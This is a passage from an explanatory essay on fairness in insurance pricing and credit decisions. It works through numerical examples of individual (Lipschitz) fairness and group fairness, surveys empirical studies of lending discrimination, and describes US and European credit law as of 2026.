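*α-Fair Insurance Pricing* defines individual fairness as a minimum ratio α between premiums, applied only within a risk class, a set of policyholders with the same permitted traits. It also requires each class's premiums to cover its expected claims, so that no class subsidizes another. Among the premiums that meet both conditions, the insurer chooses those with the smallest average squared error relative to actual claims.

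For the sports cars, actuarially fair premiums are $800 for men and $600 for women, a ratio of 0.75. At α = 0.9, the method raises the women's premium to about $700 and lowers the men's to about $778. The class then pays $762 on average, slightly more than its expected claims of $760. The paper reports from simulations and case studies that insurers can compute such premiums easily, and that different values of α can represent the rules of different American states.

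At α = 1, everyone in a class pays the average claim for that class. The paper describes this as pure solidarity. But it is the same as the blind premium, $760 for a sports car and $440 for a small one, which Lindholm and colleagues reject because the type of car is a proxy for sex. The average man still pays $192 more than the average woman. The discrimination-free premium would reduce that gap to $120, but it would violate the paper's solvency condition, since sports-car drivers would pay $700 and claim $760 on average.

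## Lending: equal treatment of applicants and equal outcomes for groups

A lender has a better reason than the online seller to treat customers differently, because some customers will cost it money. American courts accept creditworthiness as a justification for a gap between groups. But the lender can't know in advance who will repay. It relies on scores that contain errors and are based on records affected by past disadvantage. Someone whom lenders have always refused, for example, has had no chance to build a record of repayment. *Black Loans Matter* (Weber, Botros and colleagues, 2020) cites an official estimate that 20% of American adults are underserved for credit. These adults are more likely than others to belong to a minority, and the credit bureaus have either no file on them or one that is thin or outdated.

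### Three group standards for loans

Group fairness can mean several things for a lender:

- Equal approval rates means that the lender approves the same share of each group. This is statistical parity for a yes-or-no decision.
- Equal opportunity means that among applicants who would repay, the lender approves the same share of each group. Moritz Hardt, one of the researchers behind the Lipschitz definition, proposed it with two colleagues in 2016.
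- Calibration means that among applicants with the same score, the same share repays in each group.

Suppose 1,000 people apply from each group, and 700 in group A and 500 in group B would repay. The lender earns $500 on each repaid loan and loses $2,000 on each default. For now, assume the lender can foresee who will repay.

| Rule | Approved in A | Approved in B | Repayers refused | Defaulters approved | Profit |
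|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone who would repay | 700 | 500 | 0 | 0 | $600,000 |
| Approve 60% of each group | 600 | 600 | 100 in A | 100 in B | $350,000 |
| Approve 50% of each group | 500 | 500 | 200 in A | 0 | $500,000 |

Approving exactly those who would repay satisfies equal opportunity, since every repayer in both groups gets a loan. But the approval rates are then 70% in A and 50% in B. This gap equals the gap in base rates, which Eva calls base rate tracking. Approving 60% of each group equalizes the approval rates but violates equal opportunity, because only 86% of the repayers in A get a loan, while all of those in B do.

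The loans may not benefit the 100 people in B who default. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) showed that equal approval rates can lower a disadvantaged group's average credit score, because defaults damage borrowers' records.

A lender that has to equalize approval rates would approve 50% of each group rather than 60%, because it earns more that way. It would then refuse 200 good applicants in A and help no one in B. To prevent this, a regulator would have to require a minimum approval rate as well as equal rates.

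Equal approval rates also break the Lipschitz condition if the metric treats all likely repayers as alike and all likely defaulters as alike. Suppose the lender approves 60% of each group, drawing lots where necessary. A likely repayer then has an 86% chance of a loan in A and a 100% chance in B, while a likely defaulter has no chance in A and a 20% chance in B. The distance is zero in both comparisons, so the condition requires the chances to be equal. As with the loan advertisement, only a rule that gives everyone the same chance could satisfy both standards. The lender would have to ignore likely repayment, and it would lose $600,000 if it approved 60% of all applicants by lottery.

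### When the lender can only estimate who will repay

If the lender had perfect foresight, it could approve exactly those who would repay and satisfy both equal opportunity and the Lipschitz condition. The two can conflict when the lender has to rely on scores. Suppose the same 2,000 applicants each have a score of 90 or 40, and the scores are calibrated, so that in both groups 90% of applicants who score 90 and 40% of those who score 40 would repay.

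| | Score 90, would repay | Score 90, would default | Score 40, would repay | Score 40, would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 540 | 60 | 160 | 240 |
| Group B | 180 | 20 | 320 | 480 |

The lender breaks even on applicants with an 80% chance of repaying, so it approves everyone with a score of 90 and refuses everyone else. This treats people with equal scores equally. But of the applicants who would repay, it approves 77% in group A (540 of 700) and only 36% in group B (180 of 500).

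To raise B's figure to 77%, the lender would have to approve about 64% of B's low scorers, or 514 people, of whom 309 would default. It would lose less by reducing A's figure to 36%, which would require refusing more than half of A's high scorers. Either way, people with the same score and the same chance of repaying would get different decisions.

The Lipschitz condition can't resolve this conflict, because what it allows depends on the metric. Both remedies violate the condition if we measure distance between applicants by their scores. If we instead use whether they will repay, the lender's original rule violates it, but nobody can apply that metric until the loans are over.

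The conflict is general. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that, unless prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates, no score can meet three conditions at once: it is calibrated in each group, repayers have the same average score in both groups, and defaulters have the same average score in both groups.

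A study by Hendren and colleagues linked American credit records to tax data. It found that among people with the same credit score, Black borrowers and those from low-income families fell behind on payments more often than others. By the standard of calibration, their scores were therefore too high. But among people who went on to repay equally well, these groups had received lower scores, which suggests that their scores were too low. An auditor who reports only one of these results can make the scores look biased for or against these groups.

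Errors can also harm a group whose base rate is no lower. Suppose that 600 of the 1,000 people in each group would repay. Group A has detailed credit files, which let the lender give half its members a score of 90 and the other half 30. Group B's files are nearly empty, so everyone in it gets 60. These scores are calibrated too. But with a break-even point of 80, the lender approves 450 of A's 600 repayers and nobody from B. The Lipschitz condition allows this if distance is the gap between scores, since a metric based on scores treats the lender's ignorance about B as a difference between people. (With a break-even point of 50, the lender would approve everyone in B, including 400 people who would default, so ignorance can also work in a group's favor.)

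Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly Is Noise?*, found that American credit scores are less precise for groups that lenders have historically underserved. The main cause was thin credit files, and the models' inability to use protected traits contributed much less. They estimated that making scores equally precise would remove about half the disparity in mortgage approvals. If they are right, better data on some applicants would reduce the gap between groups without requiring lenders to treat equal risks differently.

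### Mortgages and car loans

The best-known study of mortgage prices, by Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, uses a test that resembles individual fairness. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies, cover the losses if borrowers default on the mortgages they guarantee. In return, they charge a fee set by a table, according to the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. Two borrowers in the same cell of the table pose the same credit risk to the lender, so the distance between them is effectively zero, and credit risk can't explain any difference in their interest rates.

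Weber and colleagues report that the 2019 version of the study covered 3.2 million mortgage applications and 10 million refinancing applications. Black and Latino borrowers paid 0.079 percentage points more in interest than others on home-purchase mortgages and 0.036 points more on refinancing. On a $300,000 loan, 0.079 points is $237 a year, and the extra interest totaled $765 million a year. Algorithmic lenders also charged these borrowers more, but the differences were smaller, at 0.053 and 0.020 points. The version published in 2022 put the total cost at over $450 million a year.

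An interest rate is only part of the price of a mortgage, because borrowers can pay more at the start, in what are called discount points, to get a lower rate. In *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?*, Bhutta and Hizmo (2021) found gaps in interest rates by race and ethnicity among federally insured loans, but differences in points offset them. Lenders offered everybody the same combinations of rates and points, and minority borrowers tended to choose higher rates with fewer points. A regulator who compares only rates could therefore find a violation even where similar borrowers had the same options.

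Estimates of discrimination in mortgage approvals have also fallen as data have improved. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025) had access to the recommendations of automated underwriting systems that don't use race. Differences in risk explained most of the racial gap in refusals. A gap of one or two percentage points remained, and risk factors missing from the data explained at least some of it. So most of the gap in approvals would remain if lenders had to treat equal risks equally.

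The evidence of unequal treatment is stronger for car loans. Butler, Mayer and Weston linked credit bureau records to information on borrowers' race and found the gap of 1.5 percentage points in approvals that Chen and colleagues cite. They estimated that discrimination prevented more than 80,000 people a year from getting a loan. Black and Hispanic borrowers also paid interest rates about 0.7 percentage points higher than otherwise similar borrowers, yet defaulted less often. If lenders had charged more only because they correctly saw a higher risk, these borrowers should have defaulted more often. The gap in rates shrank by nearly 60% under a federal enforcement policy that ran from 2013 to 2018. Many car buyers borrow through the dealer, who often has some discretion over the rate. This may help explain why unequal treatment looks worse in car loans than in mortgages.

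Better prediction can widen the gap between groups even without unequal treatment. In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) predicted defaults on American mortgages with a traditional statistical model and with machine learning. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to benefit from the switch to machine learning. In a simulated market, it increased the differences in interest rates both between and within groups, mainly because the new model could fit more complicated relationships between the permitted variables and default, not because it could infer race from them. Deleting proxies would therefore have done little to prevent the wider gap. A Lipschitz condition based on the new model's scores wouldn't prevent it either, because borrowers whose rates moved apart would also have moved apart in the metric.

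### Subgroups that parity checks miss

Weber and colleagues, who worked at IBM and the bank Wells Fargo, argue that individual fairness would help lenders find discrimination that group standards overlook. A bank's compliance staff usually compare a few broad groups, so they can miss unequal treatment within a group, as in subset targeting. Their invented example has two types of applicant, and the only relevant difference within each type is race.

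| Applicants | Approval rate | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1, Black | 80% | 10% |
| Type 1, white | 60% | 25% |
| Type 2, Black | 20% | 30% |
| Type 2, white | 40% | 15% |

If the types are equally common, both races have an approval rate of 50% and an average offered rate of 20%. A model might produce this pattern by using ZIP codes to favor wealthy Black neighborhoods over poorer ones. The pattern would violate the Lipschitz condition, because type 2 applicants have a 20% chance of approval if they are Black and 40% if they are white.

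The disparity in this example is easier to detect than it looks, because more loans go to the type with the higher approval rate. Black borrowers pay 14% on average and white borrowers pay 21%. A bank that compared the rates on its completed loans would notice the difference, although it might conclude that white borrowers were the ones treated unfairly.

A bank could also check subgroups directly, but there are too many to list. If it records ten yes-or-no facts about each applicant, it can define 59,048 subgroups by requiring some facts to be true and others to be false. With a metric, the bank doesn't need the list, because it only has to specify which facts shouldn't matter.

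In 2019 several customers complained that Goldman Sachs, which issued the Apple credit card, had given women much lower credit limits than their husbands. Weber and colleagues speculate that the bank considered personal income and ignored household finances, which would hurt homemakers even if women as a whole did as well as men. New York's financial regulator investigated and in 2021 reported finding no unlawful discrimination.

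Their proposal also suits the way banks divide their work. Banks keep the staff who build a model apart from those who check it for bias, so that the builders can't manipulate the test. The builders therefore can't see the data on protected traits that many methods for group fairness need during training. Under the proposal, the risk department would learn a metric from those data and give only the metric to the builders, much as the public body does in the scheme of Dwork and colleagues. The department could, for example, train a simple model to predict race, then have the metric give no weight to the combination of features that best predicts race.

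The training method, called SenSR, looks for changes to applicants' records that the metric counts as small but that make the model's predictions much worse. If moving high-income applicants to poorer ZIP codes has this effect, the model is relying on the ZIP code, and training continues until the model no longer does so. The method limits the average harm from such changes, so it can miss a few badly treated people whom the original condition would protect.

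As evidence, Weber and colleagues return to the experiment of Mukherjee and colleagues on predicting who earned more than $50,000. They compare an ordinary model, a model trained for group fairness, and a model that combines SenSR with the EXPLORE metric. The gap is the typical difference in how often the model is right about men and women with the same actual income level.

| Model | Gap by sex | Gap by race | Consistent across marital status |
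|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.179 | 0.089 | 84.8% |
| Trained for group fairness | 0.082 | 0.070 | 80.7% |
| SenSR with EXPLORE | 0.065 | 0.044 | 96.6% |

Training for group fairness made the model less consistent than the ordinary one, while the individual method did better on every measure in the table. But the individual method also used group information, because its metric came from pairs chosen by sex or race. The experiment tested income prediction, not lending. A small gap on this measure also wouldn't by itself satisfy a court.

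A test on real credit data gave weaker results. *Identifying, measuring, and mitigating individual unfairness for supervised learning models* (Shahsavarifar, Chandran and colleagues, 2023) used 52,588 public records from a lender to compare two ordinary models with versions trained for individual fairness. One version used SenSR and the other used IFGB, a similar method for decision trees. The researchers, from Microsoft and the consultancy EY, used 8,501 records to learn the metric and left sex out of the data for the main model.

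Both methods made the models treat similar people alike more often but made them somewhat less accurate. The chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer fell from 67.7% to 65.5% with SenSR and from 68.5% to 66.5% with IFGB.

The gap between the sexes barely changed. The table shows the share of repayers whom each model wrongly flagged as likely to default. Equal opportunity requires this share to be the same for men and women.

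| Model | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 38.9% | 33.6% | 5.3 points |
| SenSR | 41.1% | 35.9% | 5.2 points |
| Ordinary decision trees | 38.2% | 32.6% | 5.6 points |
| IFGB | 34.4% | 28.5% | 5.9 points |

Shahsavarifar and colleagues conclude that individual fairness didn't worsen group fairness. The gap between groups widened slightly with IFGB, but probably by too little to matter. The results don't suggest that a lender can rely on individual fairness to close it. The researchers also measured similarity with the same metric they used in training, which favors the models trained on it.

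### American credit law in December 2026

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers business loans as well as consumer credit, and servicing and debt collection as well as approvals, according to *12 CFR Part 1002*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) page for the regulation that implements the act. For almost fifty years, that regulation said that Congress had intended an "effects test", meaning liability for disparate impact. The CFPB removed the test in April 2026 and added a statement that the act doesn't provide for it. The change took effect on July 21, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. A lender that uses a neutral criterion now violates the regulation only if somebody designed or applied the criterion as a proxy, intending to help or hurt people because of a protected trait.

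The dispute is mainly about how to read the statute. The CFPB argues that the act bans discrimination "on the basis of" certain traits but has no language about effects. The Fair Housing Act, by contrast, forbids lenders and landlords to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race, and in 2015 the Supreme Court relied on those words to allow disparate-impact claims. The CFPB also worries that lenders who fear such claims will start considering race when designing their policies.

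Opponents cite a 1976 Senate report that said courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices. They add that the act makes intent a factor in setting punitive damages, which would be pointless if every violation were intentional, and that Congress rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 to limit the act to intentional discrimination. One federal appeals court has held that the act allows disparate-impact claims, and two others have assumed so without deciding. The Supreme Court hasn't ruled on the question, and the CFPB acknowledges that courts make the final decision on what a statute means.

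Civil rights and community groups sued in Massachusetts on October 29 to overturn the change (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). It was the second suit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

Federal agencies had already begun to abandon such cases. In the spring, the CFPB told Congress that it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination (Venable, *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026). In August, the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims (Berry, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026). Borrowers can still bring such claims over mortgages under the Fair Housing Act, but it doesn't cover car loans, where the evidence of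 unequal treatment is stronger.

The CFPB also restricted special purpose credit programs, which lend to people who would otherwise not get credit. A bank could previously reserve such a program for people of a particular race or sex if it followed a written plan. Companies that lend for profit may no longer use race, color, national origin or sex to decide eligibility. If they use another protected trait, such as age, they must have evidence that each borrower would otherwise be denied the loan because of that trait. In August, seven federal agencies withdrew 2022 guidance that had encouraged these programs, according to *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance* (Volkova, 2026).

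A third change affects advertising, the subject that prompted the Lipschitz definition. The old regulation barred lenders from discouraging applications. Rouzer says this rule had stopped lenders from choosing to avoid Black communities when they placed branches or marketed loans. The new version covers only statements that the lender knows or should know would make a reasonable person expect a refusal or worse terms because of a protected trait. Encouraging one group to apply doesn't count as discouraging people who never saw the message. A bank that shows its best offer mainly to white visitors could therefore violate the Lipschitz condition without violating this part of the regulation.

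Some states are moving in the opposite direction. New Jersey adopted a disparate-impact rule in December 2025 that covers home lending, and the Mortgage Bankers Association sued in September 2026 to block it (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The association says that the rule lets challengers rely on national or census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants, and doesn't require them to show that the gap is large or statistically meaningful. It says lenders, in contrast, must prove that no less discriminatory option existed. No judge had ruled on these claims when the article appeared.

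Massachusetts has applied disparate impact to a lender's software. In July 2025 its attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest. According to the attorney general, Earnest's model used the average default rate at each applicant's college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. Two graduates with the same finances could get different decisions because of how others from their colleges had repaid their loans, so the model would also have violated individual fairness under a metric based on an applicant's own finances.

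### European credit law

European law still prohibits a version of disparate impact, which it calls indirect discrimination. Directives from 2000 and 2004 apply this ban to race and sex discrimination in the supply of goods and services, including credit. A neutral practice that puts one group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

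A newer directive on consumer credit, which has applied since November 20, 2026, bans discrimination on many more grounds but lets lenders offer different terms if objective criteria justify the difference. It also bars lenders from assessing creditworthiness with data from social networks or sensitive data on matters such as health, religion or ethnic origin. If a lender uses automated processing, the applicant can ask for a human to review the assessment.

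The scores themselves can also come under data protection law. The European Court of Justice held in a December 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, that producing a score counts as an automated decision about a person if a lender relies heavily on the score to decide whether to grant credit. European law generally restricts such decisions and gives people a right to contest them.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk. It requires developers of high-risk systems to check training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and allows them to use sensitive data to do so under strict conditions. The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

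None of these laws adopts the Lipschitz condition or sets a fixed limit on the gap between groups, but each resembles one of the notions in the literature:

| Rule | Closest notion | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on disparate treatment | Individual fairness, with people who differ only in a protected trait at distance zero | Doesn't limit differences between people who are merely similar |
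| Disparate impact and indirect discrimination | Equal approval rates or prices | The lender may justify a gap, for example by creditworthiness |
| Special purpose credit programs | Group fairness through separate lending rules | Optional for lenders |
| European limits on sensitive data | Blindness | Other data can act as proxies |
| AI Act checks for bias | Group fairness | The act doesn't say which measure to use |

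Disparate impact starts from a group standard, but lenders can defend their decisions on the basis of creditworthiness, which brings it closer to an individual standard. In the example with perfect foresight, approval rates of 70% for one group and 50% for the other would be enough to raise the question of discrimination. The lender could answer that it had approved exactly the people who would repay.

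### Searching for a less discriminatory model

A lender with a good justification for its policy can still lose a disparate-impact case if another policy would have served the same purpose with a smaller gap between groups. For software, this means looking for a less discriminatory model, one that predicts repayment about as well but gives the groups more equal outcomes.

Different models often predict equally well, which is called the Rashomon effect. Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants from each group and money for 1,000 loans. One model relies on the length of each applicant's credit history and the other on rent payments. With either model, 900 of the 1,000 borrowers repay.

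| Model | Approved in A | Approved in B | Gap in approval rates | Borrowers who repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit history | 600 | 400 | 20 points | 900 |
| Rent payments | 530 | 470 | 6 points | 900 |

The lender loses nothing by switching to the second model. To find it, the lender can train many models with different variables or settings and compare them. It can also penalize the gap during training, which favors predictions that are both accurate and more equal. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) argues that because these alternatives are often available, the law should require companies to make a reasonable search for them before using a model.

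The search also partly answers Eva's objection that there is no principled way to choose between metrics based on equally accurate models. A regulator could prefer the metric that puts the protected group closer to everyone else, since a Lipschitz condition based on it would allow a smaller gap. But at least 70 applicants in A who would have received a loan under the first model don't get one under the second. If accuracy is the only test, neither these applicants nor the people in B whom the first model refused can show which model is correct.

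A lender also has to decide when to stop searching for a less discriminatory model. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2025) show that a model can look less discriminatory on past applicants without being so on new ones. They conclude that a purely numerical definition won't work, and that the legal test has to consider what a reasonable search would have found. As the mortgage lenders describe it, New Jersey's rule would make it difficult to decide when to stop, because they would have to prove that no better alternative existed among a practically unlimited number of models.

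The legal objection is that the lender needs to know or estimate applicants' race to measure the gap. Romero reports that the Mortgage Bankers Association argues that the safest way to comply with New Jersey's rule is to make choices based on race, which federal law forbids. But comparing the effects of two models is different from giving either model an applicant's race. Both models in the example treat applicants with the same record identically, whatever their group, whereas the rank rule charged A2 and B1 different rates for the same score. In comments to the CFPB, several lenders asked it to confirm that they could keep estimating applicants' race to check their policies, partly because other federal and state laws still make them liable for disparate impact.

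## Combining protection for individuals with protection for groups

A less discriminatory model can narrow the gap between two groups while still treating applicants with the same record alike. But if the groups' base rates differ, some of the gap will usually remain. Closing it often means making different decisions about people with the same score, so protecting groups seems to conflict directly with protecting individuals.

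Reuben Binns argued in 2020 that this conflict is only apparent. He held that both kinds of standard depend on a judgment about which differences people should be held responsible for. In Benítez-Peña and colleagues' summary, Binns attributes the problem to how we apply fairness measures to data that social inequality has already shaped, not to the principles behind the measures.

The example of the eight loan applicants partly supports this. Group B's average score is 20 points below group A's. Suppose the whole difference comes from choices applicants should be held responsible for. Then the gap between two people's scores is the right distance, the score rule treats similar people alike, and nobody has grounds to object that B pays four percentage points more. Now suppose instead that lenders used to refuse credit to everyone in B, and that this lowered each member's score by 20 points.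 A fair metric would add the points back before comparing people. If the lender sets rates by the corrected scores, the members of B pay 5%, 11%, 11% and 13%, and both groups pay 10% on average. In each case, the same judgment about responsibility settles whether the rates are fair to individuals and whether they are fair to groups. The two conflict only if we hold people responsible for the whole difference when we compare individuals and for none of it when we compare groups.

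But the judgment doesn't determine who pays for correcting the scores. The correction doesn't make anyone in B more likely to repay, and the lender's average rate has fallen from 12% to 10%. If the lender needs 12% to cover its losses, it has to add two percentage points to every rate. A2 then pays 11% instead of 9%, while B1, who is equally likely to repay, pays 7%. A2 never refused anybody credit, so a principle that people shouldn't be held responsible for what they didn't do seems to protect A2 as well.

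The correction also assumes that everyone in B lost the same 20 points. If B1 comes from a rich family and could always borrow, B1 gains from a disadvantage that other people suffered. A lender that knew each applicant's history could correct each score separately, which would remove this part of the conflict. Most lenders know much less than that, so they will still face the conflict in practice even if Binns is right about the principles.

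### Fair affirmative action

Dwork and colleagues proposed a way to handle groups that are far apart under the metric, which they call "fair affirmative action". It requires parity between a protected group S and everyone else, T. It keeps the Lipschitz condition within each group but relaxes it between them. They think this makes particular sense when the distances between members of different groups are less reliable than the distances within a group. The method works like this:

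1. Match the members of S with members of T so that the matches cover T evenly and the average distance between a person and their match is as small as possible. One person can have a mix of matches, and similar members of S must have similar mixes.
2. Solve the firm's linear program for T alone, with the usual condition. In the firm's loss, each member of T counts once for themselves and again for the members of S matched with them.
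3. Give each member of S the average treatment of their matches.

In the earlier example, the bank has two loan advertisements, with 100 customers in S and 900 in T. The ten high-credit members of S match with high-credit members of T at distance zero. The other 90 can't all match with low-credit members of T, who make up only a tenth of that group. Since these 90 people are all alike, each must be matched with the same mix of one-ninth low-credit and eight-ninths high-credit members of T. If the bank then shows the better offer to high-credit members of T and the lesser one to the rest, the chances of seeing the better offer are as follows.

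| Customers | Number | Original rule | Fair affirmative action |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, high credit | 10 | 100% | 100% |
| S, low credit | 90 | 0% | 89% |
| T, high credit | 810 | 100% | 100% |
| T, low credit | 90 | 0% | 0% |
| **All of S** | **100** | **10%** | **90%** |
| **All of T** | **900** | **90%** | **90%** |

The hostile bank can no longer target S by replacing the lesser offer with an insult. Doing so would now drive away 10% of each group on average, whereas before it drove away 90% of S.

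A simpler method would require parity and drop both the matching and the condition between the groups. But a hostile bank could then show the better offer to the 90 low-credit members of S and the lesser one to the ten with high credit. This also reaches 90%, and it satisfies the condition within S because the two clusters are at distance 1. The bank would be creating a self-fulfilling prophecy by picking the members of S who are least likely to repay. The matching rules this out because pairing S's high-credit members with T's low-credit ones would raise the average distance from 0.8 to 1.

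Dwork and colleagues also proved a limit on how badly the method can break the condition between groups. For each member of S, the excess is the largest amount by which the difference in treatment from any member of T exceeds the distance between them. The average excess across S is never larger than the average matching distance. The bank example reaches this limit. The low-credit members of S, who make up 90% of the group, are at distance zero from the low-credit members of T but have a chance 8/9 higher, so the average excess is 90% of 8/9, or 0.8.

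### Who bears the cost

The 90 low-credit members of T have the clearest complaint. They never see the better offer, while most of the 90 people in S with the same credit now do. But if the bank can make as many offers as it likes, these members of T are no worse off than before. The bank bears the cost, because it makes the better offer to about 80 extra people who are less likely to repay.

If the bank has only 820 better offers, the number it made originally, parity means giving them to 82% of each group. About 73 low-credit members of S gain the better offer, while 72 high-credit members of T and about one of the ten high-credit members of S lose it.

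The bank may also respond by making everyone worse off. When it decides what to show high-credit members of T, it is in effect deciding for 820 high-credit people and 80 low-credit members of S. If showing the better offer to someone with low credit costs the bank more than 10.25 times as much as withholding it from someone with high credit, the bank does best by showing all 1,000 customers the lesser offer, which also satisfies parity. Dwork and colleagues mention a variant in which the firm's loss counts only members of T, which would prevent this outcome here. They suggest it for firms that know too little about S to have a view, or that have a special legal status because of past discrimination against S.

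For the loans themselves, American law would regard the method as disparate treatment if S were a racial group.

### Changing the metric instead

Dwork and colleagues describe an alternative that keeps the Lipschitz condition for everyone but changes the distances. The rationale is that the original metric doesn't capture potential people couldn't develop because of unequal access to resources. The strongest members of S should then count as similar to the strongest members of T, even if the records of those in S look weaker. The regulator would look for the metric closest to the original under which the two groups are only a small Earthmover distance apart. The new metric would mainly change distances between the groups and, apart from some rescaling, preserve those within each group.

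Adding 20 points to every score in group B is a change of this kind. The distances within B stay the same, but the Earthmover distance between the groups falls from 20 points to 10. The largest gap in average interest rates that the condition permits therefore falls from four percentage points to two. This gap doesn't fall to zero because the scores are still distributed differently within each group. The middle two applicants in A score close to the best in their group, while the middle two in B score close to the worst in theirs.

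The bank's customers show that this can produce absurd results. About 90% of S are alike, and so are 90% of T. If we keep the distances within each group, the only way to reduce the Earthmover distance to zero is to place S's low-credit members next to T's high-credit members, and S's high-credit members next to T's low-credit members. To avoid this, a regulator would have to shrink the distances within the groups as well or accept some remaining distance between them.

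The choice between the two approaches also affects who can complain. Under fair affirmative action, the low-credit members of T can show that the bank broke the condition, and the bank has to defend the exception. A new metric can define these customers as different from the people they compare themselves with, so they can no longer show a violation, even if the bank has not justified the difference in treatment. Objections to the metric therefore matter even more here, because the whole argument for preferential treatment depends on it. Dwork and colleagues left the treatment of several overlapping protected groups for future work.

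### A Lipschitz condition for groups

Eva would abandon the individual condition and apply the same idea to groups. In place of two people we compare two groups, and the difference in their average treatment may not exceed the distance between them. For a model that predicts some trait, Eva measures that distance by the difference in base rates. This gives one half of base rate tracking:

|average score of A − average score of B| ≤ |base rate of A − base rate of B|.

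The other half requires the difference in scores to be at least as large as the difference in base rates, so the two halves together require the differences to be equal. The eight applicants' scores pass, because the group averages, 75 and 55, match the base rates. If the lender took ten points off every score in B, it would widen the gap to 30 points, violating the first half. If it gave everybody a score of 65, it would eliminate the gap, violating the second. Base rate tracking prevents a lender from exaggerating or hiding a difference between groups, but it doesn't require parity.

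One objection is that base rates may differ because of past discrimination. Eva replies that the criterion applies to predictions, and that a lender may still favor the disadvantaged group when acting on those predictions. That would leave room for fair affirmative action.

Eva's main argument is that we can compare two groups by their base rates without choosing a metric on people, whereas individuals have nothing comparable to a base rate. This advantage is smaller than it seems. A lender learns who repays only from the loans it makes, and records can be biased, as when a court counts arrests instead of crimes. Someone also has to choose which trait to predict.

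The group standard can detect unfairness that the individual one permits. Suppose half of group C has a score of 80 and half has 40, while everyone in group D has 60. Both groups have a base rate of 60%. A lender could fold the scale at 60, so that 40 becomes 80. Everyone in C then has 80 and everyone in D still has 60. No two people's scores are further apart than before, so the Lipschitz condition holds, but base rate tracking fails because the groups' average scores now differ by 20 points.

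Eva goes further and claims that group criteria detect all six of the discriminatory practices on Dwork and colleagues' list at least as well as the Lipschitz condition does. The claim is weakest for the self-fulfilling prophecy and reverse tokenism. If the lender swaps the scores of B1 and B4, so that B1 has 40 and B4 has 80, group B's average is still 55 and base rate tracking is still satisfied. The swap violates the Lipschitz condition, however, because A2 and B1 are equally likely to repay but A2 has a score of 80 and B1 has 40.

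Eva makes three replies. First, the Lipschitz condition's success means little, because we have no principled way to choose the metric. Second, the swap wrongs B1 but isn't systematically unfair to group B, and if the lender had a malicious plan, no statistical test could reveal its intentions. Third, if the lender swapped many scores, other group criteria such as calibration or equal error rates would detect the swaps.

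The first reply requires too much of the person complaining. B1 needs only agreement that B1 and A2 are alike, not a complete metric, and that agreement is easy to get when their files match. The third reply works when the lender makes many swaps, but not when it makes only one. Suppose 250 members of a group have a score of 80, and the lender swaps one of them with somebody who scored 40. The expected share of repayers at a score of 80 falls from 80% to 79.84%, while chance alone typically moves the share by about 2.5 percentage points. Reverse tokenism may involve only one victim, so group tests are likely to miss it.

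Some of the criteria that Eva would add also conflict with base rate tracking. Eva cites a proof that, outside trivial cases, scores can't track base rates and also have equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates across groups. Calibration is compatible with base rate tracking because scores that are calibrated in each group automatically satisfy it.

### Averaging over many subgroups

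Kim and colleagues propose a standard between these two, called metric multifairness. It applies the Lipschitz condition to the average of a set of pairs instead of to every pair. For each set C on a chosen list, a rule f must satisfy

average of |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ average of d(x, y) + τ,

where both averages run over the pairs in C, and τ is a small tolerance. If the list contains every single pair, we get back the original condition with some slack.

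With only a few large groups on the list, the protection is very weak. For the eight applicants, let the distance again be the gap between scores divided by 50. The average distance over all 16 pairs of one person from A and one from B is 0.475. The lender could therefore give everyone in A a 70% chance of approval and everyone in B a 30% chance, since the difference of 0.4 is below that average. A4, who scores 50, would then have a higher chance of approval than B1, who scores 80. If we add to the list the pairs of people from different groups who both score 80, the lender's rule no longer meets the condition, because their average distance is zero and their chances differ by 40 percentage points.

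Kim and colleagues therefore want a long list of overlapping sets, such as all those that a few yes-or-no facts can define. With this approach, nobody has to write down the whole metric. Experts judge the distance for a random sample of pairs, and the required sample grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. Ten yes-or-no facts define 59,048 subgroups and about 1.7 billion pairs of subgroups, but checking the pairs of subgroups would take at most about twice as many judgments as checking the subgroups, if the smallest set on each list is equally common. Very small sets remain a problem, because a random sample will contain few of their pairs.

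The standard also gives some protection to individuals. Suppose the pairs in one set are 0.02 apart on average and τ is 0.01. Then for at least 90% of those pairs, the difference in treatment exceeds the distance by at most 0.3, on a scale of predictions from −1 to 1. This bound is loose, and the other 10% of pairs have no guarantee. However, because the standard averages absolute differences, unfairness in one direction can't cancel unfairness in the other the way it did when the lender swapped two scores.

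### When parity and individual fairness are compatible

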